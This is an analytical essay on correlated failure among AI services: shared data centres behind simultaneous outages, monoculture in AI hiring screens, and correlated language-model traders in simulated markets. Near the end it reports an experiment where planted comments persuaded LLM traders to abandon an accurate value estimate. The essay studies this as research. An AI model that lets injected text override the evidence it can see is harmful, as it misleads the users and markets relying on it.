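Anthropic's rental of computing capacity from SpaceX has grown quickly. SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in May by the software developer Willison (2026), put the rent at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic's filing described two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Neither side can give notice on the first agreement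 before January 2027, or on the second before March.

Those terms create a risk separate from equipment or software failure. SpaceX could end both agreements by the end of May 2027, and some of the replacement capacity arrives later, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, Amended*. This is unlikely while SpaceX has no better use for the chips, because it would lose its largest customer, but it would become more likely if SpaceXAI needed them for Grok.

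### How often chance would produce an overlap

AI outages are now common enough that two on the same day need no special explanation. The network-testing company Ookla analysed 471 days of US complaints to Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. It counted a day as a disruption day for a service when complaints exceeded ten times that service's daily median. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had a combined six disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

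If these disruption days fell at random and independently within the 90 days of early 2026, at least two of the four services would have a disruption on the same day about five times in the quarter. Three or more would coincide about once in 15 months. At the rate of early 2025, even two would coincide no more than once in about 20 months. On the morning of the outages, Walker (2026) called it unusual for three services to go down together in *Widespread AI outage underway*. The figures above are consistent with that, though Ookla's count doesn't include Grok.

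The count is only a rough guide to downtime because it measures complaints. A service that doubles its users will draw more complaints about the same fault. The method also exaggerates Claude's troubles relative to ChatGPT's. Claude drew almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 40% of the way through the period, which lowers the median that sets its threshold. By a rough estimate, five-sixths of Claude's days since then have had more reports than that median. ChatGPT draws a large and steady stream of complaints, so a short failure may never reach ten times its median. Its two disruption days in early 2026 may therefore leave out shorter outages. In July, OpenAI had four incidents in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

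Counting by the day also leaves out the most suggestive fact about 3 September, that Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other. Claude had at least four outages across several models between 8 July and 24 August, according to the notices copied by Pulsetic, so one every two weeks is a fair assumption. If Grok fails as often and each outage lasts three hours, a Claude outage and a Grok outage would overlap by chance about once every two years, but would start within ten minutes of each other only about once in 39 years.

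Outages probably cluster in American working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes. If they all fell within 50 hours of each week, the 39 years would shrink to about 12. Looking for patterns afterwards also makes any coincidence seem more remarkable than it was, and a status notice can appear some time after the fault begins. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the overlap between the Claude and Grok outages.

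### Claude and Grok: a shared site

The obvious alternative is that a failure in Memphis took machines away from both Claude and Grok, and the layout of the two sites supports this. If Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, Grok was presumably running in Colossus 2, where Anthropic is also a tenant. Anthropic was therefore probably renting capacity in whichever building failed.

Claude users received messages that its servers were overloaded, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), although that detail comes from an AI-written summary. Either a sudden loss of machines or a sudden rise in users would produce such messages. Anthropic listed only versions of Opus, Mythos and Fable as affected, and not its smaller Sonnet and Haiku models, which would make sense if it serves different models from different places.

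Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok. A shared cause could still explain both outages, because Anthropic has other suppliers and could have moved the work. In March 2026, a network fault inside Anthropic's infrastructure disrupted Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for almost ten hours. Anthropic ended that outage by moving the affected work to healthy machines, as it explained in *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026).

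The evidence that the Memphis breakdown caused Claude's errors is still circumstantial. The overlap, the rental and the breakdown itself are established, but the causal link is a good inference that neither company confirmed at the time. SpaceXAI's apology could have been meant for other tenants, since *xAI's Colossus Cluster* (measuredai, 2026) reports that Google, Cursor and the open-weight developer Reflection had also signed up for its capacity.

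The cause inside Memphis is less clear. A month earlier, Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reported that gas turbines at Colossus had developed cracks, and that SpaceXAI had installed batteries to smooth the power swings that strain the turbines. Wayt and Pau's *xAI’s Fast, Cheap Data Center Build-Out Has Hidden Costs* described reliability problems with the company's temporary power and cooling. A power or cooling failure could stop a data centre, but so could a network fault or a bad software update.

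### ChatGPT and Gemini: users moving over

ChatGPT failed more than an hour after Claude and Grok, and OpenAI was not among the known tenants in Memphis. Some people suggested that users who couldn't reach Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would be a small version of the cascades in Motter and Lai's model.

The relative size of the services makes this less likely than it sounds. Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT's website drew almost five times as many visits as Claude's in October. If every one of Claude's visitors had switched, ChatGPT's traffic would have risen by about a fifth. The actual increase must have been far smaller, because Claude was only partly down and many people wait instead of switching. Traffic from software is harder to judge, because programs that send failed requests to another provider do so within seconds and may repeat each one several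 times.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't rule out a surge, since engineers or automatic systems might misroute traffic when responding to one. But OpenAI has also caused routing failures on its own. It traced errors in ChatGPT and Codex during an earlier outage to a configuration update whose routing changes were incompatible with an internal service. OpenAI's outages of 19 and 23 July also began between 7 and 8 a.m. Pacific time, so an unrelated fault at 7:43 would be less of a coincidence than the odds alone suggest. An independent error is the most likely explanation for ChatGPT's outage, though not by a wide margin.

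Users moving between services may better explain the trouble at Gemini. It lasted from 7:45 to 8:15, which almost exactly matches the 34 minutes of OpenAI's routing error but not the start of the trouble at Claude and Grok. If a fifth of ChatGPT's visitors had gone to Gemini, its traffic would have risen by nearly half. The same number arriving at Claude would have almost doubled its traffic. A small provider is therefore an unreliable backup for a large one, even if the two share no suppliers. But some of the complaints may have come from people who saw headlines about AI outages and blamed the wrong service.

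### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each company could settle most of this with its records from the minutes before its errors began. Records from later minutes are less useful because retries increase the number of requests whatever the original cause.

| Record | Shared dependency | Users moving over | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests arriving before the errors | Normal | Rising quickly | Normal |
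| What fails first | A site or service that both companies use | A limit on capacity | Something different at each company |
| Recovery | Follows repair of the shared part, or moving work away from it | Follows a fall in demand or added capacity | Each at its own pace |

The decisive questions are whether machines in Memphis serving the affected Claude models became unavailable at about 6:26, and what triggered ChatGPT's routing error. The place to check the second is the write-up OpenAI later attached to its incident page.

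Outages can reveal hidden dependencies. In June 2025, Google Cloud copied a faulty policy update around the world within seconds, and many of its services failed for about three hours. Several Cloudflare services also failed. Cloudflare is a separate company with its own network, but one of its storage products relied on an outside supplier that failed along with Google Cloud, as Tauschek recounts. Customers who had bought from both companies as a safeguard could have lost service from both.

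### What a second subscription buys

The value of a backup on 3 September depended heavily on which one a customer had. Claude's trouble lasted 170 minutes by Anthropic's notices.

| Backup for Claude | Minutes of those 170 when the backup also had trouble |
|---|---|
| Grok | 166 |
| ChatGPT | 34 to 93 |
| Gemini | Up to 30, unconfirmed by Google |

Switching from Claude to Grok gave a customer four more minutes of service, while switching to ChatGPT gave between 77 and 136. Some requests to Claude and ChatGPT still succeeded while their outages overlapped. A second subscription can therefore remove much of the downtime, even though the services are not independent, provided the customer has already tested its own prompts and tools on the other model.

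One morning's outages can't establish how much infrastructure two providers generally share. The rental is reason enough to treat Claude and Grok as a single service when planning for outages. Claude and ChatGPT look like a safer pair, but Amazon, Google and CoreWeave each supply both developers, and the public record rarely links a failure to a specific supplier. On 23 July, maintenance at an "infrastructure provider" removed network routes that ChatGPT relied on. The provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic then caused a second wave of failures in other regions. OpenAI (2026) described the incident in detail and listed planned repairs but did not name the provider, so customers who keep Claude as a backup can't tell whether the same accident could stop Claude.

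To judge how well one provider would back up another, a buyer would need to know which sites and clouds run the models it uses, and roughly what share of the work each site or cloud handles. It would also need the causes of past outages, with the suppliers named, to estimate what fraction of downtime the two providers share. Finally, it would need to know how much capacity the backup provider will reserve for it when the other provider's customers all switch over at once. An ordinary subscription is least useful then, because the customer has to compete for whatever capacity is free.

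AI companies can reasonably object to publishing the locations, since a list of the buildings behind each model would help an attacker. They could still give large customers the information in confidence, as some financial rules already require of banks' suppliers. They would have to keep it up to date. A buyer who mapped Anthropic's suppliers in April 2026 would have left out Memphis, because Anthropic did not sign that agreement until May.

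## Hiring with the same model everywhere

Two AI services that run in different buildings on different chips can still make the same mistakes. A status page wouldn't show these mistakes, because both services would be working normally. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in hiring, where many employers sort applications with software from the same few vendors. If a widely used model underrates a good applicant, one employer after another may turn that person down.

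### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Employers can lose by sharing an algorithm even when it is more accurate than their own judgement and nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same applicants. Every applicant has a true value that neither firm can see. Each firm can rank the applicants by its own judgement or use an algorithm's ranking, which is somewhat more accurate. The firms' own rankings contain independent errors, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same errors. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant still available.

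The model also needs a rule for how rankings go wrong. In the Mallows model, a standard choice, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ⁻ᵈ, where *d* is the number of pairs of applicants in the wrong order and a higher φ means greater accuracy. Suppose three applicants are worth 100, 50 and 0. A private ranking with φ = 2 puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the shared algorithm with φ = 2.15. The average value of each firm's hire is then as follows:

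| Choice of the two firms | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use private rankings | 62.07 | 62.07 |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 63.60 | 61.52 |
| Both use the algorithm | 61.65 | 61.65 |

Using the algorithm raises a firm's result from 62.07 to 63.60 if its rival doesn't use it, and from 61.52 to 61.65 if its rival does. So both firms use it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

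The firm that hires second bears the loss. The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire from 71.4 to 73.3, but the second firm must then take the applicant whom the same algorithm ranked second. In this example, that applicant is worth exactly 50 on average, the same as one chosen at random. If each firm made its own ranking, the second hire would be worth 52.7 on average, because the second firm would sometimes find that the first had passed over the best applicant.

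With these applicants, the trap exists only in a narrow range, when the algorithm puts the best one first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own judgement. Above it, the extra accuracy outweighs the lost independence. The loss is also small, at 0.7% of the value of a hire, or 3.5% of the improvement over hiring at random. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in an example with bell-shaped errors, and a fall from 0.552 to 0.551 in another with three firms. Under the Plackett–Luce model, another standard rule for ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

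The theorem therefore shows that sharing a model can hurt in normal conditions, but not that it usually hurts much. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derived a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The philosopher Brian Hedden and Raghavan put the limit for firms that choose freely at a factor of two. Losing half the value would still be serious, so the small losses in worked examples are more reassuring than the limit. A ratio also cannot describe cases where a bad hire costs a firm more than the person produces, and Kleinberg and Raghavan constructed some in which sharing turns a total gain into a loss.

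### Whether different models make different mistakes

Buying from a different vendor than its rivals keeps a firm independent only if the vendors' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

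| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Two models were more likely to agree on wrong answers if they shared a company or architecture, or if both were more accurate. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than others. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often, even if they came from different companies. On Hugging Face, the increase was smallest for accuracy, at 5 points, compared with 6.6 for the same company and 7.6 for the same underlying architecture.

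More accurate models also make fewer errors, so two models can agree more often when both are wrong without failing together more often. But the second model then catches a smaller share of the first one's remaining errors. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. A Google model and one sold by the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

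Studies suggest that a model's family or type is a poor predictor of its errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to make rough estimates of quantities. The models' average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65, after corrections for a few extreme values, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another class of AI product at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one product in that class.

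Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a better predictor of shared errors. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, after controlling for length and the mix of characters. Answers that compress well together have a similar structure, even if they differ in meaning. Pairs of models with less similar structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average correlation was a modest −0.22, but difference in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once they controlled for structure. Groups of five models chosen for structural difference gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. A buyer can run this test without knowing how any vendor trained its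 models.

### How much agreement counts as too much

All these measurements compare models against a baseline of independence, and the result can depend on how that baseline is defined. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their results were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy and each model gets 95% of them right, while the other half are hard and each model gets 45% right. The two would then match on about 70% of questions, even if they had nothing in common except the test.

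In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from Kim and colleagues, who included Garg. They added a difficulty for each answer option to the baseline, to account for some wrong answers being tempting. Most of the excess agreement on Helm shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

The choice of models also affects the measured correlation. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to err independently. As they added other companies' models, the OpenAI models began to look alike. When the data include only similar models, a weakness they all share looks like a hard question. Low measured correlation could therefore mean that the models are independent or that they all share a flaw, and Jo and colleagues could not tell which was true of Helm.

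The error correlation reported in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of forecasting, overstates how much the models it tested have in common. Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions about future events to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. Their errors correlated at 0.77, and Spiro concluded that they act as "a single oracle with noise". But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1 and is the same for every forecaster. Even two people who know nothing and always answer near 50% would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors. The same caution applies to the CV ratings that Kim and colleagues compared with human scores, since any mistake in the human score counts as an error for every model.

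The raw overlap in errors matters most to someone who uses a second model to check the first. If each model misses 10% of tumours and both miss the same 6%, the second catches only four in ten of the first one's misses, whether the rest are hard to see or the two models learned from the same scans. Using another vendor's model may help if the overlap comes from shared training, but not if the scans lack the necessary detail. Cases that human experts find easy but every model gets wrong would suggest shared training.

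### Applicants whom every model rejects

Shared errors harm an applicant most when every employer's model makes them. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 20 language models that rated real CVs. Up to 20 firms with the same job description each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview if the firms chose at random, compared with 75% if they all used the same model. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Using different models therefore removed most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but much remained, some of it presumably because certain applicants were unsuitable.

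Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, are more optimistic. They tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompts. The models were clearly similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also changed a single model's predictions, so two employers that use the same model may still reach different decisions. However, rejection by all 50 models is a strict test of exclusion, and few people apply to 50 employers.

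The best evidence from real applications comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that has job applicants play short online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on the gameplay of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role. It did not recommend applicants who scored below 0.5, which usually ended their applications. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

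Of the people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. Of those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% for all ten. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, those figures would have been roughly 3% and 0.02% if the decisions had been independent. Identical models explain little of the difference, since very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. But the models shared input. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance counted in every application during that time.

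Bommasani and colleagues compared these figures with an experiment that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment matched what independent decisions would produce, which they take as a sign that the excess at pymetrics comes from having a single vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters had made the invented applicants about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability, and even independent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak ones. This is the same problem as question difficulty, and it probably explains some of the gap between 4% and 0.02%.

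The researchers also had pymetrics score a sample of applicants for jobs they had not applied to. Of 939 people scored by 495 models, none failed them all, and the least successful still passed 52. But applicants had applied to only 1.24 jobs on average. Within the range of jobs that similar applicants had tried, a person would need to send 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

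### The defence of a single ranking

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that applicants need jobs, and sharing an algorithm does not change how many jobs there are. Suppose 100 people apply to 90 firms with one job each. Ten people get nothing whether the firms use 90 different rankings or share one, in which case it is the bottom ten. A firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere moves down its list, so rejection by one firm does not imply rejection by the next, even when both use the same list. Under different rankings, a person whom every firm ranks second can end up without a job if each firm hires a different favourite.

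Kim and colleagues' own simulation supports this. When they gave 30 firms one job each and let 60 applicants choose among their offers, sharing a model no longer increased the number of applicants left without a job. The successful applicants did best when all firms used the same model, because those ranked highest received many offers and could pick the firm they liked. Applicants who sent 30 applications instead of one were about seven times as likely to get a job if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if firms shared a model. A single ranking reduces the advantage of people with time to apply everywhere. Firms did worst with one shared model picked at random and best when each used one of the latest models, because the accuracy of those models helped more than the greater variety of a random selection.

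In a manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Kathleen Creel, one of the leaders of the pymetrics study, argues that applicants have a chance at a job only if they get past screening and are considered by a human. Creel says that people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would reduce their exclusion, and suggests adding some randomness to each firm's screening. Hedden and Raghavan answer that applicants who are screened out still had a chance beforehand, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance when the season began. They also doubt that passing the screening helps someone much if they don't get the job.

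The two sides are largely describing different stages of hiring. A screening like that of pymetrics recommends anyone above a set score, so the number who pass isn't fixed, and correlated models can keep more people from ever reaching a recruiter. The number of jobs is closer to fixed, though some may go unfilled if many firms pursue the same few applicants. Whether reaching a recruiter matters in itself depends on how differently recruiters and models judge applicants. If recruiters often recognise good applicants whom the models undervalue, then someone rejected everywhere never meets a person who could correct the mistake. If recruiters look for the same things as the models, more interviews will mostly lead to later rejections. The pymetrics study can't settle this because it did not test how well game scores predict performance at work.

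Creel also worries that the same people will lose every year, and long unemployment does more harm than the same number of jobless months spread over many people. Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate rankings do not guarantee turnover. If two firms with one opening each rank three applicants A, B, C and C, B, A, then B gets no job, and B still gets none if both firms reverse their lists the next year. The example does not show how common this is. A sensible algorithm would also respond to new qualifications, but pymetrics did not let applicants retry its games for 330 days.

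Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single system should be easier to audit because its ranking leads directly to the outcome. The pymetrics study partly supports this. Because one vendor held all the records, researchers could follow the same applicants across 156 employers and rerun old decisions. Across all jobs combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, which is within the American guideline that one group's rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. But 10.6% of individual positions broke the guideline for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. An auditor therefore has to examine each job's model separately, and the vendor has to open its records first.

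### Combining several models into one

Hedden and Raghavan's most useful argument for policy is that a single system can contain diversity. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 applicants using estimates with random errors, and compared separate estimates for each firm, one shared estimate, and an ensemble, which is a shared ranking based on the average of all the firms' separate estimates. Firms hired the best people with the ensemble, did almost as well with separate estimates, and did worst with the single shared estimate. With the ensemble, every decision uses all the firms' information instead of only one firm's.

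An ensemble can also reduce the risk that everyone keeps choosing familiar options and never discovers better ones. In simulations where firms learned over 200 rounds from the people they hired, separate systems again did better than one ordinary shared system, and the ensemble lost the least value overall.

These simulations assume that the estimates err independently. Among the small models that estimated quantities, errors correlated at about 0.65. At that correlation, the formula for the variability of mixed grassland implies that the average of five models would have 85% of the error of one, compared with 45% if they were independent, and adding more models would never bring it below 81%. Correlation also weakens the case for separate vendors, so it doesn't favour either side, but it does mean that a buyer should test whether extra models improve the estimates before paying for them.

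The benefit of training several models also depends on why they make errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies several models trained on the same data. If a model fails on someone because of chance in its training, other training runs may succeed, and some methods make joint failure much rarer. If the data contain nobody like that person, the models may all fail. Suppose a group of well-qualified people makes up one in a thousand of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people misses the group entirely 37% of the time. Reducing that risk to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600, however many models the developer trains.

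Ensembles can also be expensive, since someone has to collect the data and build each model, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that ensembles may be impractical. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), who include Creel, argue that ensembles may not produce the fairer decisions expected of them. An ensemble can replace several suppliers if the aim is better judgement, the models' errors differ enough and somebody will pay for models that rarely change the decision.

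### When nothing fixes the number of losers

The argument from fixed jobs works because one applicant's rejection leaves a place for another. Hedden and Raghavan say this is roughly true of loans and university places but not of film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor. It isn't true of medical diagnosis either. If two hospitals use the same model and it misses a tumour, a second opinion from the other hospital doesn't help the patient, and nobody else is healthier as a result. A fixed number of places also doesn't limit the damage when many trading models sell at once or one attack works against all of them.

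The hiring model fits outages even less well. Hospitals that share one AI system all lose it at once, whereas independent systems would rarely fail together. In the hiring model, a shared ranking leaves the same number of applicants without jobs in every round, so there is never a round in which everyone loses.

The ensemble argument doesn't apply to outages either. Five models behind one login may give better answers than any of them alone, but they all become unavailable if the login fails. A backup has to run elsewhere and work on its own, but it doesn't need to make different mistakes. Two copies of the same open-weight model in separate data centres can cover for each other after a fire, whereas Claude and Grok both depend on machines in Memphis, although different companies trained them. Testing whether two services reject the same applicants therefore can't replace checking whether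 they share data centres, or vice versa.

Something like the hiring problem returns once an outage has begun and customers compete for spare capacity at other providers, because accepting one customer may mean refusing another. But the amount of spare capacity isn't fixed, and there is none if all the providers fail together.

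## Language models as traders in a simulated market

When employers use the same hiring model, the job one applicant loses usually goes to another. But traders who use the same model can harm people who have never used it, because their orders move the market price. If thousands of them overvalue the same stock at once, everyone who buys it pays too much. Bank regulators faced a similar problem long before anyone traded with language models, because steps that made each bank safer could also make many banks more likely to fail together.

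### Banks that diversify in the same way

In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, Haldane and May (2011) applied ideas about food webs to banks. May had shown in 1972 why large random food webs tend to be unstable. The paper's simplest model has *N* banks and *N* unrelated kinds of asset. Each asset has a small probability ε of losing so much value that a bank holding nothing else would fail.

If each bank holds a different asset, any one bank fails with probability ε and all of them fail with probability εᴺ. If every bank holds an equal mix of all the assets, the banks either all survive or all fail, and they fail with probability *N*ᴺεᴺ/*N*!. For two banks and an ε of 1%, the results are as follows:

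| Holdings | A given bank fails | Exactly one bank fails | Both banks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different asset each | 1% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| The same mix of both assets | 0.02% | 0% | 0.02% |

Holding the same mix makes each bank 50 times less likely to fail but doubles the chance that both fail. With five banks, it makes the failure of all five 26 times as likely. In the two-bank example, the shared mix is worse only if losing both banks does more than 198 times as much harm as losing one, or 18 times if ε is 10%. The argument for diversity that Haldane and May draw from this therefore depends on how fast harm grows with the number of failures and on how risky the assets are.

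Beale, Rand and colleagues studied this conflict between what suits each bank and what suits the system in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). They note that economic disruption tends to grow disproportionately as more banks fail at once. In their models, the expected cost of multiple failures depends largely on how much risk the banks carry and how much their holdings differ. A regulator could therefore encourage banks to diversify differently from one another, and might then be able to ask them to hold less spare capital.

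According to Haldane and May, banks had also come to manage their risks with the same statistical models before the 2008 crisis. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* reported that the physicist Neil Johnson warned against basing policy on such simple analogies without testing them against data, and asked whether anyone would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. Researchers can test the idea more directly with language models by giving many of them the same market and recording every order.

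### The part of trading that never averages out

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits each trader's action into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between an asset's true value and its price, pushing the price towards the value. The residue is everything else, such as reactions to recent trends, commentary or a shortage of cash.

Suppose an asset is worth $120 and trades at $100, and a model typically buys 1.2 shares for each dollar the asset is underpriced. The corrective part of its order is 24 shares. If it buys 30, the other six are residue.

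Independent residues largely cancel, because one trader buys a little too much while another buys too little. Write σ² for the variance of one trader's residue and ρ for the average correlation between two traders' residues. The variance of the average residue of *N* traders is then

σ²[(1 − ρ)/*N* + ρ]

This is the square of the formula for the variability of a mixed grassland, rearranged to show that the variance stays at or above ρσ² however many traders join. The table shows the remaining variance as a multiple of σ².

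| Number of traders | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 |

Going from 10 traders to 100 removes 90% of the remaining variance if their residues are independent, but only about 8% if the residues have a correlation of 0.5.

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 market scenarios that varied the price gap, recent price movement, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model for each scenario, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so the average correlation was a little under 0.5, close to the right-hand column of the table.

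More capable models had more similar residues. Ross and colleagues measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by ratings from people comparing chatbot answers. Both measures predicted how strongly two models' residues were correlated (*p* < 0.001 and *p* = 0.001). Combined with whether the two models shared a provider, MMLU-Pro scores explained 58% of the variation between pairs, and the ratings explained 48%. Sharing a provider made no significant difference on its own.

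Two models' residues can be correlated even if the models don't share mistakes. Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the price gap, although the scenarios also contained analysts' views. If two good models both give sensible weight to those views, their shared good judgement counts as residue. The dispute over correlated errors in multiple-choice tests was about the same problem of what to subtract first. Weaker models may also answer less consistently, which would lower their correlation with any other model.

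A higher correlation also doesn't always raise the floor, because better models may have smaller residues. If ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while σ² falls by 40%, the floor does not change. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both ρ and σ², but they report a single floor for all seven models together. Their panel shows that stronger models trade more alike, but not whether they leave more uncorrected error in a market.

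The cause of the similarity is also unsettled. Ross and colleagues suggest overlapping training data, or training that steers models towards answers people prefer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) supports the second explanation, reporting a correlation of 0.70 among agents that run the same preference-trained model. With that correlation, averaging even an unlimited number of agents would reduce error no more than using one or two independent ones. But agents running the same model would be expected to resemble each other, so the result doesn't explain why models from rival companies are similar.

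### Better prices, until every trader gets the same false report

Ross and colleagues next put language models into a simulated market with a single asset. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. In each market, many separate traders ran on the same language model and traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. A market maker raised the price when buy orders exceeded sell orders and lowered it otherwise.

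The price stayed closer to the true value on average as language models replaced more of the noise traders. With language models alone, the average error was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The error was smaller for models that traded more strongly when the price differed from the true value. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests, but it traded the most cautiously and so corrected prices most slowly. According to the paper, language models also made the market's worst moments less stable, even though they improved average pricing.

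Random trading is an easy baseline to beat. The language models received an estimate of the asset's true value every round, so a one-line program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would also have beaten the noise traders. The result still shows that similar behaviour is not always harmful. If traders are all roughly right, their similar trades move the price to the correct level faster.

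In the last experiment, every language model received eight comments each round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and all three models' orders always moved the price towards the true value. In the other, all eight comments claimed that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower one. With no noise traders left, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market of noise traders alone. Only 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's moved the price towards the true value. Sonnet's share was below the 50% expected from random orders.

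The experimenters largely determined the size of that error. If every trader fully accepts that the estimate is 25% to 30% too high, an asset worth $100 will trade at about $77 to $80. Any trader who followed the instruction would make the same mistake, whether human, language model or simple program. The experiment shows that these models could be persuaded to abandon an accurate estimate they could see, but not that their similarity to each other caused the error.

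It also tests an extreme case, in which the false report reaches everyone and nobody hears a correction. If all traders have enough cash and respond equally strongly to a gap between the price and their own estimate, the price settles at the average of their estimates. That average is about $89 if half of them receive the false report and the rest keep the correct value of $100, and about $98 if only a tenth receive it. A variety of information sources protects a market against this kind of error much better than a variety of models that all take the same news feed.

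### Whether more providers would help

Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers would not address the main cause of correlated failures. They also say that two strong models from different companies are more alike than two weak ones from the same company. Their data are too limited to support either claim with much confidence.

The 21 pairs come from only seven models, and each model appears in six of them. One unusual model can therefore shift six results, which makes the *p*-values look more convincing than they are. The paper lists eight models for its panel experiments, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Any seven of them include only three same-provider pairs, so an effect of sharing a provider could easily go undetected.

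The comparison with weak models rests on even less evidence. Meta's two models had the lowest chatbot ratings of the eight, so that measure gives one weak pair from the same company. The two models with the lowest MMLU-Pro scores came from different companies. The measures differ most on OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, which has the second-lowest MMLU-Pro score and the third-highest chatbot rating. Newer models have since overtaken Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the eight, so the trend might strengthen, level off or reverse among the best models of late 2026. The much larger study of multiple-choice errors did find some extra agreement within companies.

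An appendix to the paper gives a better account of what mixing models can do. It divides the residue into a part common to one model family, a part common to all traders, and a part specific to each trader. If these make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the variance, the floor with one family is 60% of a single trader's variance. With five families of equal size, the family parts partly cancel and the floor falls to 36%. Adding more families could not bring it below 30%. More providers would therefore remove much of the risk, but not the part that comes from shared news or from traders running out of cash at the same time.

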